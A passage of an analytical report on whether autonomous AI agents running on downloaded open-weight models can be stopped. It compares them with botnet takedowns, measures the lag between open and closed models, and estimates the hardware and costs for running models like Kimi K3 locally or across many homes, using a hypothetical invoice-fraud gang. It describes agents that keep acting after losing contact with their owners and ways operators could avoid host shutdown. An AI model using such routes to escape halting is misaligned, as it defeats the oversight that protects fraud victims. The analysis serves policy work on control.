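A sinkhole has to stay in place for as long as the bots survive, which can be years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examines six years of records from Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows. Defenders had cut most of it off from its operators in early 2009 by blocking the web addresses it used to get instructions, but nearly a million machines were still infected when the study appeared.

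In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% in the year after its peak, so it took about a year and a half to halve. Asghari and colleagues could find no effect from the national centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers. In many countries the infections disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows they infected. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored their warnings.

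Leftover bots are a risk because the operators may regain control of them. In March 2009, the defenders twice made small mistakes that let Conficker's operators update part of the botnet. The new version had a peer-to-peer channel and a much longer list of web addresses for defenders to block. In April the operators used it to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought.

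### Bots wait, agents may not

Asghari and colleagues write that after a takedown, bots "basically remain waiting" for their operators to reconnect. A GameOver Zeus bot could record passwords and relay messages, but people decided which accounts to empty and where to send the money. When defenders cut the bots off from those people, the thefts stopped, even though the program was still on hundreds of thousands of computers.

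In this respect a botnet is more like a hybrid agent than a local one, because its decisions come from elsewhere. Sinkholing a botnet resembles a model provider closing an account, so in the two-by-two table of the invoice fraud, a botnet belongs closer to the hosted row than its location suggests. The GameOver operation is good evidence that defenders can cut a large number of machines off from a remote decision-maker, but weak evidence about machines that each have their own decision-maker.

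A local agent that loses contact with its owner still has its goal, its tools and its model. If its messages stop getting through, it can try another service or pick another target. How well it does this depends on the model, and the Toronto worm experiment, described later, offers some evidence on this. An agent might also notice that its new contacts are useless and look for others, whereas a bot can only follow the recovery steps its programmer wrote.

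The Conficker worm is a partial precedent. It needed orders to sell fake antivirus software but not to spread, since each infected machine searched for new victims. In most countries the number of infected machines didn't peak until around the end of 2010, well over a year after defenders had blocked the operators' main channel. Asghari and colleagues suggest that the peak came when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. Cutting off the operators had done little to stop the worm from spreading, which was the only thing it could do without them. An agent with a capable local model could do far more on its own.

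File-sharing networks are a closer match for local agents in that each computer had a user who chose what to look for and could install a different program if the old one stopped working. A sinkhole could not have left these users idle, because they did not depend on orders. A population of local agents would combine this independence with the scale of a botnet.

The comparison has different implications for each of the three meanings of halting. The record is discouraging for stopping a single program. Owners were slow to remove even software that stole from them, and the owner of a local agent usually wants it to run. Rossow and colleagues mention that defenders can sometimes disinfect a computer remotely through a flaw in the malicious program, but security researchers at the time considered this unethical because it might damage the computer.

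The record shows that one coordinated operation can reach nearly all of a botnet's active machines through the botnet's own protocol. The programs kept running but became harmless because they depended on orders. Local agents might not depend on orders in this way.

The record is most useful for the third meaning, ending a harmful activity while the programs keep running. CryptoLocker failed without its servers because it needed something from outside the victim's computer, and an agent that needed a bank account or a registry's approval would fail without it in the same way. Rossow and colleagues also proposed feeding Zeus large amounts of false banking data, so that the stolen passwords would no longer be worth the effort, and using lists of infected machines to block spam. Neither measure requires the program to be waiting for orders.

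Such measures still have to come early enough to prevent serious losses. GameOver Zeus had operated for more than two and a half years before the takedown, and the FBI estimated the losses at over $100 million.

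## Benchmark measurements of how far open-weight models trail

A local agent can do only what its model is capable of, and the models people can download have so far trailed the best hosted ones. Researchers usually express this gap as a capability lag, and their estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, and some comes from how researchers calculate the lag.

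### Measuring a lag

To measure an open-weight model's lag at release, a researcher takes its score on a test and finds the first day on which a closed model, one whose weights its maker keeps private, scored at least as high. The lag is the time from that day to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index, an estimate of general capability from Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release.

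The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the average lag over every day of the year will be longer than the average over release days alone. On December 3, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1 and 177 days behind on December 3. Its score of 323 matched that of Claude Fable 5, from June.

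For 64 days, people could get Fable 5.1's level of ability only from a host. On December 3, the newest closed model that the best open model could match was 93 days old. Neither figure predicts when an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index that day with a score of 368.

Raschka's earlier cases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

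### Three lags for Kimi K3

According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 alarmed people in Washington and Silicon Valley, where officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The new model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites).

How far behind it was depends on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a different measure from the Progress Index. A preliminary score on research organisation Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Raschka's estimate of 95 days on the Progress Index falls in between. A few days of the difference come from the starting date,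 since scaling01 counted from the announcement on July 16 and Moonshot planned to publish the weights eleven days later.

The Intelligence Index combines a set of tests using weights that its makers choose. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total, and Kimi K3 is good at both. ECI uses *item response theory*, a method from school examinations that treats models as students. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. In the simplest version, the chance that the model answers correctly is

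P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts models tested on different questions on one scale. Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions and also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. People don't have to decide how much each benchmark should count, but they still choose which ones to include.

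A single figure also doesn't show which abilities an open model has matched (Lambert, 2026, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives several examples. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 63% of comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, scored 41%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. An agent that works for days accumulates a long record, so this weakness may affect it more than the overall lag suggests.

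### How strict the comparison is

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it identified the best open-weight model available and the last date when the closed frontier was not significantly better than that model. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

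The "not significantly better" criterion makes the measured lag shorter. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. A closed model that scored higher in 90% of the resamples would thus count as matched. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, as Raschka does, the average lag rose to six months.

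That makes Epoch AI's figure of four months lenient, and Raschka's 64 days is shorter still. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an unusually strong release, or the Progress Index may favour the kind of work the model does well. Comparing a single release day with an average over five months also exaggerates the difference.

### Tests that developers can and can't see

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain that a company can raise its score on a public test by building many training exercises that closely resemble the test's tasks. Both closed and open-weight developers can do this, but because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, Epoch AI thinks their developers probably do it more aggressively.

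The clearest case is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated in April. The model was about level with GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's tests, but about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results.

V4 Pro did well against Opus 4.6 on familiar public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on two tests that are at least largely private. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a largely private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%.

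Eight months made a large difference in practice. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260, and V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if V4 Pro solves a task one time in five, GPT-5.5 would solve it about three times in four.

The pattern extends beyond DeepSeek. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

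Private tests can also exaggerate a lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions needing to find a provider that runs such models correctly and keeps no data. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented processors and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result, so configuration errors probably don't explain the eight-month lag.

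The private results are probably the better guide to what a local agent can do, since real tasks don't come from a published list. Similarly, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combination of tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

### Closed models that stay private

All these calculations use the date a closed model became available to others, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced it on April 7 for selected partners, and in June released Fable 5, which has about the same estimated ECI score, to the public. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before Fable 5 came out. The equivalent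 gap for GPT-4 was 218 days.

Such delays can be longer than the lag itself. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If Mythos already had that level of ability in mid-February, the first open-weight American model to reach it came about nine and a half months after the first closed one. Throughout that time, a company could have switched the capability off. But for the first 114 days, people outside Anthropic and its partners could not try the model, so they had less chance to learn what to prepare for.

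A private model also allows an estimate of when open models will reach today's best closed one. In July, scaling01 projected from the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores that they would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. Moonshot's own trend, which was steeper, gave December 23, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have beaten both dates, since it matched Fable 5.1 in early November. However, that result was on the Progress Index, where Kimi K3 had already looked better than it did on ECI.

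### What Mozilla's figures imply

Mozilla measures the lag using tasks closer to what agents do. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the length of software tasks that agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours.

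Mozilla's fit to these data gives a lag of about 4.4 months. To turn that into a difference in task length, one needs the time that closed models take to double their horizon:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ closed models' doubling time)

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. If horizons double every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model's horizon is 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times the best open model's. When the closed model's horizon is 12 hours, the open model's is about 7 hours. If horizons double every 3.9 months, the ratio is about 2.2 and the open model's horizon is about 5.5 hours.

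Mozilla gives both doubling times and assigns 3.9 months to open models and 5.5 to closed ones. If these rates continued, open models would make as much progress in one month as closed models make in 5.5 ÷ 3.9 = 1.41 months. The lag would shrink by 0.41 months every month and vanish in a little under eleven months. Swapping the two rates reverses the forecast. Open models would then make only 3.9 ÷ 5.5 = 0.71 months' worth of progress each month, and the lag would grow by 0.29 months. In general, after *t* months,

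lag = 4.4 + t × (1 − closed doubling time ÷ open doubling time)

| | Closed models double every 5.5 months, open every 3.9 (Mozilla's labels) | Closed models double every 3.9 months, open every 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag now | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Closed horizon ÷ open horizon now | 1.74 | 2.2 |
| Lag after 6 months | 1.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Lag after 12 months | none, with open models slightly ahead | 7.9 months |
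| Closed horizon ÷ open horizon after 12 months | 0.94 | 4.1 |

Some evidence suggests that a doubling time of 3.9 months describes the closed models better. According to scaling01, the frontier's horizon doubles about every four months. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth since 2024 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A fit over a longer period could still give 5.5 months, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 is consistent with its own labels, so the dispute is about which rate closed models will sustain.

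The data can't settle this. By May 2026, METR had published no horizon for an open-weight model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, so the estimate of open models' doubling time is based on old releases. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* argued that an earlier version of the test had too few tasks between one and four hours long to compare open and closed models. It had 14 in that range, where the frontier was then advancing.

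### Is the lag getting shorter?

Other measurements also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI development into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in September 2024, kept its lead for 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But three eras are little evidence for a rule, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much smaller than a halving.

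The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a British institute's estimate of how far open models trail fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's average lag instead rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 estimate, which covered the period since January 2023, to four months for early 2026.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, written in mid-2026, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. He didn't believe this result, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Coding accounted for much of the apparent catch-up. Its lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.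 When December 3 came, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

Open-weight models can thus catch up quickly in one skill even when the average hardly changes. This matters for haltability because coding is among the most useful skills for an agent that has only a computer to work with.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends a hosted model many tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model then doesn't have to discover by trial and error what a good answer looks like. In a looser form, the stronger model only grades the weaker one's answers.

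Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation of its models to Chinese labs. How much the labs gained is unknown. scaling01 looked for indirect evidence and noticed that since about August to October 2025, Chinese labs had improved faster on the Intelligence Index than American ones, despite having less computing power. But scaling01 considered this weak evidence and listed other explanations: labs that are behind can see which directions have worked, the tests in the index are easy to train for, and looking only at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs exaggerates the trend.

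All labs also need less computation over time to train a model to a given capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab that starts four months after the leader needs a little over half as much computation as the leader did, and one that starts eight months after needs less than a third. Some of the lag would therefore disappear even if the later labs copied nothing.

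A rough comparison suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored two ECI points lower. The general trend would account for a factor of about 2.3 over that time. Distillation, an efficient design or training for the tests could each explain part of the remaining factor of five. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio may be quite different.

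Distillation might make a model strong where its developer collected many examples and weak elsewhere. The Decoder raises this as a possible reason Kimi K3 trails further in attacking computer systems than in ordinary coding.

If open-weight models catch up mainly through distillation, the companies that host frontier models have some control over the lag. They can close accounts that harvest answers, or keep a model private so that nobody else can query it. If most of the catch-up comes from shared ideas and cheaper training, the lag will stay short whatever the hosts do. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would have left Moonshot little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result, although it could have learned from older models. Cloutier and colleagues expect other labs to work out each new advance eventually, and think distillation speeds this up.

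### From published weights to a running agent

The lag at release is the most useful figure for judging whether local agents can be stopped, because it measures how long a capability is available only through hosted models. Suppose the gang behind the invoice fraud had needed the general ability that Fable 5.1 introduced. From the beginning of September 2026 until November 4, it would have had to use a hosted model, and the host could have closed its accounts. After that, it could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. If CAISI's eight-month figure is a better guide than the Progress Index, the gang would have had to wait until spring 2027 for a downloadable model with that ability.

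Registries and payment services have about two to eight months to build their own ways of stopping agents before model hosts lose the power to do so. Even eight months would be tight, because these systems still lack a trusted issuer of agent identities. Open-weight models can already carry out frauds that need only last year's abilities.

But these measurements count the lag only until a developer publishes the weights, whether or not the gang can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about a hundred times as many as the quantized model that Hu and Rong describe on a Mac Mini. Smaller models trail further. Mozilla finds that the best model for a single server scores ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best for a single GPU scores 23 points below. The 64-day lag therefore measures how soon the gang could have downloaded a model as good as Fable 5.1, but not how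 much it would have had to spend on machines to run it.

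## The hardware needed to run a capable agent locally

Few people own a machine that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, though anyone can download it. The main obstacle is memory. A model generates text in *tokens*, which are short words or parts of words, and the processor must read weights from memory for each token. Two formulas estimate whether a machine can hold a model and how fast the model can run.

### Memory and speed

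The memory for the weights depends on their number and precision:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Unquantized models commonly use 16 bits per weight, so one with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB. At four bits it needs 13.5 GB. Real four-bit files are usually a little larger because they include scaling factors and store the most sensitive layers at a higher precision.

The machine also needs memory for the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for each token of the agent's record so the processor doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. In most models, the cache grows in proportion to the record's length.

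Speed has an upper limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. A *dense* model uses all its weights for every token, so the processor reads the whole model each time. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article about the best models for Apple's largest laptops, gives the example of a dense model with 70 billion weights, which takes up about 40 GB at four bits per weight. A laptop that reads 546 GB per second can produce at most about 14 tokens per second with this model (546 ÷ 40), and in practice it produced 8 to 12.

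In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to small sub-networks called experts, and the processor reads only a few of these for each token. The machine still needs memory for all of them, since the next token may use different ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion per token. It takes up 63 GB, but the processor reads about 2.6 GB per token. The same laptop could in theory produce more than 200 tokens per second with it, but produced 40 to 60. The formula is more accurate for dense models, because other work takes a larger share of the time when there are few weights to read.

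Quantization therefore reduces both the memory a model needs and the time per token. A mixture-of-experts design reduces only the time.

### What Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its model card, which Dell's *Kimi K3* reproduces. At four bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 TB. The files came to 1.561 TB when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them.

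The technical details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explain the difference. Moonshot stored only the experts at four bits. Their roughly 2.72 trillion weights take up about 1,446 GB, including an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. The remaining 57 billion or so weights are stored at 16 bits and take up the other 115 GB.

vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, gives the smallest official set-up as a server with eight of the newest data-centre processors, either Nvidia GB300s or AMD MI355Xs. Eight processors with 288 GB each hold 2,304 GB, which leaves about 740 GB for the KV cache and everything else. Eight of Nvidia's slightly older B200s hold 1,536 GB, 25 GB less than the weights alone, so running the model on those takes sixteen. Hyperstack also ran the model on 32 H100s, an older type that the official guide doesn't list, and rents all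 32 for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days.

Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed gave a similar range for frontier-capable systems, from eight to sixteen GPUs for standard configurations to 72 or more for mixture-of-experts ones. The low figures are enough to run the model, and the high ones suit a company with many customers.

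Kimi K3.1 Pro probably needs the same machines as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as that model with much more training after the initial phase, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* listing gives the same size, 2.8 trillion weights. The listing labels the files as 8-bit. Storing the weights in 8 bits would double the memory needed, but the label may only mean that the files pack two four-bit weights into each byte.

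The model is fast on a good cluster. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GB300s, and 370 with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. One pass through the large model's weights can then yield several tokens. The technique works best on predictable text. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and 2.6 in creative writing.

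### Cheaper ways to run it

Hobbyists have looked for ways to avoid data-centre equipment. On the forum of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 page, one user recommended linking 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, which would cost a little over $100,000 and use up to 2,500 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. The user also considered four Mac Studios with 512 GB each, but that version was no longer on sale. Some of the advice on the forum is wrong, such as an estimate of 35 H100s that was based on eight bits per weight.

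Another user suggested four gaming cards and 2 TB of ordinary server memory. The reply called this "almost certainly unusably slow", but the speed formula gives a slightly more encouraging result. Kimi K3 uses the same 55 billion or so 16-bit weights for every token. They take up 111 GB, so they would just fit in the 128 GB of four RTX 5090 cards. The server would then read only the chosen experts from ordinary memory, about 26 GB per token. A server processor with twelve channels of DDR5-4800 memory reads at most about 460 GB per second, which limits the speed to about 18 tokens per second.

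If the set-up reached a quarter of that limit, roughly as gpt-oss-120B did on the laptop, it would write an estimated four or five tokens per second, or almost 400,000 a day. A programmer would find that speed tedious, but it might be enough for an agent that sends a few dozen fake invoices and waits for replies. The minimum requirements in official guides assume a user who wants quick answers, which some criminals don't need.

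### Laptops and gaming cards

DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token. At four bits per weight, it would need 142 GB, too much for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. A programmer known as antirez published a version that stores most of the experts' weights at about two bits and the more sensitive layers at eight. This version takes up 80.8 GB, an average of 2.3 bits per weight, and leaves 47 GB for the operating system and the KV cache.

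Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up 15 GB at four bits. Apple's fastest laptop in the comparison reads 614 GB per second from memory, so it could produce at most 41 tokens per second with this model. A less expensive machine can also run it. Ganglani (2026) calculates in *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* that a 24 GB graphics card can hold a four-bit model with 32 billion weights. An 8 GB card can hold a model with about 8 billion weights at most, and a model with 70 billion needs at least 48 GB.

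Both models came out in April 2026, after a period of rapid improvement. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro and produces at least five tokens per second. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory did not change in that time and its bandwidth grew by only about half, so most of the progress came from the models.

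The size of the rise is less certain than its direction because Artificial Analysis tested the models at full precision on hosted servers. The article estimates that a four-bit copy on a laptop scores one to three points lower, and the two-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash probably loses more. Qwen3.6 27B, with 46 points, could therefore outperform it on a laptop, even though it needs less than a fifth of the memory.

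The article also describes the trend as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. At that rate the score would reach 102 by May 2027, but the article's forecast is 75. An index made up largely of test percentages can't keep doubling, so the trend is of little use for predicting how good laptop models will be in a year.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on an earlier form of the Intelligence Index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1, from the previous December, scored 52. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The 23-point gap that Mozilla found in 2026 suggests that single-GPU models are still well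 behind, although Mozilla doesn't convert it into months.

### Are cheap local models still weak?

Several of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought so. The software engineer who was unimpressed by models on machines under $5,000 also said the price of memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, as AI companies bought up the supply. The engineer therefore expected advanced AI to become more concentrated in large data centres and local agents to become less practical.

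The engineer may have been describing an earlier generation of models. In October 2025, six months before Qwen3.6 27B came out, the best model for a 128 GB laptop scored only 33. The argument about prices also applies much more to large models than to small ones. Kimi K3 needs about a hundred times as much memory as Qwen3.6 27B, so a rise in memory prices adds about a hundred times as much to the cost of holding it. The memory needed for a given level of ability has also fallen. In May 2024, the best laptop model took up roughly 40 GB and scored 10. Two years later, a model that took up 15 GB scored 46. That reduction in memory nearly offsets a threefold price rise, even without counting the higher score.

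Users' reports give the engineer more support than the benchmarks do. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes using local Qwen models in a small software business, where they were useful enough to recover the price of a professional graphics card in two or three months. But Ellis doesn't trust them to work unsupervised, because they sometimes repeat the same steps forever or invent facts. These faults are most common when the user quantizes a model enough to fit on a consumer card.

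Newer small models have a similar problem. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, has 26 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that it generates around 200 tokens per second on two older gaming cards and beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But in the first independent test on real coding work, it ranked below Qwen because it read the code without editing any files. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) reports that people were still debating in December 2026 whether Qwen3.8-27B is good enough for everyday work.

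The engineer was probably too pessimistic about what cheap hardware can run, but right that small models are unreliable agents. The low hardware requirement matters more for haltability when the operator is willing to supervise the agent or accept many failures. A fraudster who sends 1,000 invoices can tolerate most of them failing, but an agent that has to break into a particular network unnoticed can make far fewer mistakes.

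### Long runs

An agent's record grows with every step. On Apple's laptops, models run 30% to 50% slower once the record passes about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely practical beyond 64,000 tokens. A few long web pages can take up much of that space.

Kimi K3's designers reduced the problem. In 69 of its 93 layers, the model keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. The other 24 layers each store 576 numbers per token, so at 16 bits per number a record of a million tokens takes up about

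1,048,576 × 24 × 576 × 2 bytes ≈ 29 GB

The 740 GB left over on the smallest official server could in principle hold 25 such records. The real number is lower because the software uses some of the space and the simplest set-ups keep a copy of each record on every processor.

Unless the machine has kept the cache from the previous step, it has to process the whole record again before it can write any new tokens. To avoid this, vLLM's developers added ways to save Kimi K3's state at the end of each prompt, which speeds up long runs but takes more memory.

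A harness can also shorten the record by replacing old parts with a summary. Moonshot tried this on BrowseComp, which tests agents on searching the web for hard-to-find facts. Kimi K3 scored 91.2 when the harness shortened the record once it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when the harness kept up to a million tokens. At least for this kind of work, an agent can run for a long time without keeping a long record.

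Large models may still have an advantage in long tasks because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes the task about 37% of the time, while one with a 99.9% chance finishes it about 90% of the time. Real agents can often correct their errors, so the difference is usually smaller.

The scores on Kimi K3's model card fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 has a little over a quarter as many weights, according to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*. It scored 82.7 on a test of command-line tasks, not far behind Kimi K3's 88.3. On SWE-Marathon, a set of very long software projects, it scored 13 to Kimi K3's 42. The exact gap is doubtful because Moonshot took GLM-5.2's results from its developer and tested its own model on a slightly different version of SWE-Marathon. At four bits, GLM-5.2 would take up 350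 to 400 GB and could fit on a single 512 GB Mac Studio.

### Many agents at once

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could write 5 million tokens a day. That averages 58 tokens per second, more than the 41 a top laptop could manage with Qwen3.6 27B. Most agents are less busy because they spend much of their time waiting for a website, a program or a person.

One machine can serve several agents more efficiently together than separately, because the processor can read a dense model's weights once and use them to generate one token for every agent. This works until the processor runs out of computing power or the KV caches fill the memory.

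Mixture-of-experts models benefit from sharing weight reads only when many agents run at once, because different tokens use different experts. In each layer, Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts per token. If the choices were random, 48 agents generating tokens at the same time would need about 520 different experts, or 11 per agent. With 1,000 agents, nearly all 896 would be in use, which is less than one per agent. A large host therefore reads far fewer weights per token than someone running the model for one agent. This is one reason frontier-sized models tend to run on big clusters, even when anyone can download them.

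One configuration in vLLM's guide serves 48 sessions at a time on two servers with eight AMD processors each, plus about 2.4 TB of ordinary memory for saved caches. If all 1,000 agents in the invoice fraud were writing at once, the gang would need 21 pairs of servers, or 336 processors. If each agent spent 96% of its time waiting for replies, only 40 would be active at any moment, and one pair would be enough.

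Renting machines costs more than using a hosted model unless an operator runs many agents. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens that Kimi K3 writes, so a very active agent would cost $75 a day on the company's own service, not counting the charge for the text it reads. Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack costs $1,536 a day, so a gang would need more than 20 such agents before renting could be cheaper. Smaller operators who want this level of ability therefore have a good reason to stay with a host, which can close their accounts.

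### Splitting a model across many homes

If no home computer can hold Kimi K3, perhaps many could each hold a piece of it. This would matter for stopping agents. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights doesn't put it within everyone's reach as long as running it at scale takes specialised clusters that most people can't afford. Governments can intervene at those clusters, but a true peer-to-peer network might remove that opportunity because nobody would be in charge of it.

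Most of the progress they describe is in training. Newer methods let machines exchange data up to 500 times less often, and the volunteers who trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised their copies only once every 38 minutes. Generating text with a large model split across computers requires much more frequent communication, because each token has to pass through all the layers in order, and so through all the computers, before the next one can start.

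Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 66 gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each. If those cards were in separate homes and each transfer between homes took 30 milliseconds, generating one token would take about two seconds, even if the computers did their own work instantly. Speculative decoding might raise the speed from half a token per second to about two tokens per second. The computers also all have to be on at the same time. If each one is available 99% of the time, all 66 are available only about half the time, so the network needs spares.

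The delay is less of a problem for a large group of patient agents. While one computer works on the first agent's token, the others can work on tokens for other agents. With 66 agents, the network could write up to 33 tokens per second in total, though each agent would still get only one every two seconds. Splitting a frontier-sized model across homes is thus possible in principle, but for most purposes it is easier to rent a server or use a smaller model that fits on one machine. (The 16 linked desktop computers avoid most of the delay because they are in the same room.)

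An agent that used such a network would again depend on a protocol to find computers with the right layers, send them work and probably pay their owners. The protocol's designers could let participants refuse particular customers or require an identity, or they could leave such checks out. Even without these checks, any owner could disconnect their own machine, but that would achieve little if others held the same layers.

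### Which agents still need a cluster

| Model | Memory for weights | Smallest practical machine | Outsiders who could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | A 24 GB gaming card | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mostly at two bits | 81 GB | A 128 GB laptop | None |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 500 GB | Eight Nvidia H200s, by the official guide | The cloud company, if the operator rents |
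| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | Eight GB300s, by the official guide | The cloud company, if the operator rents |

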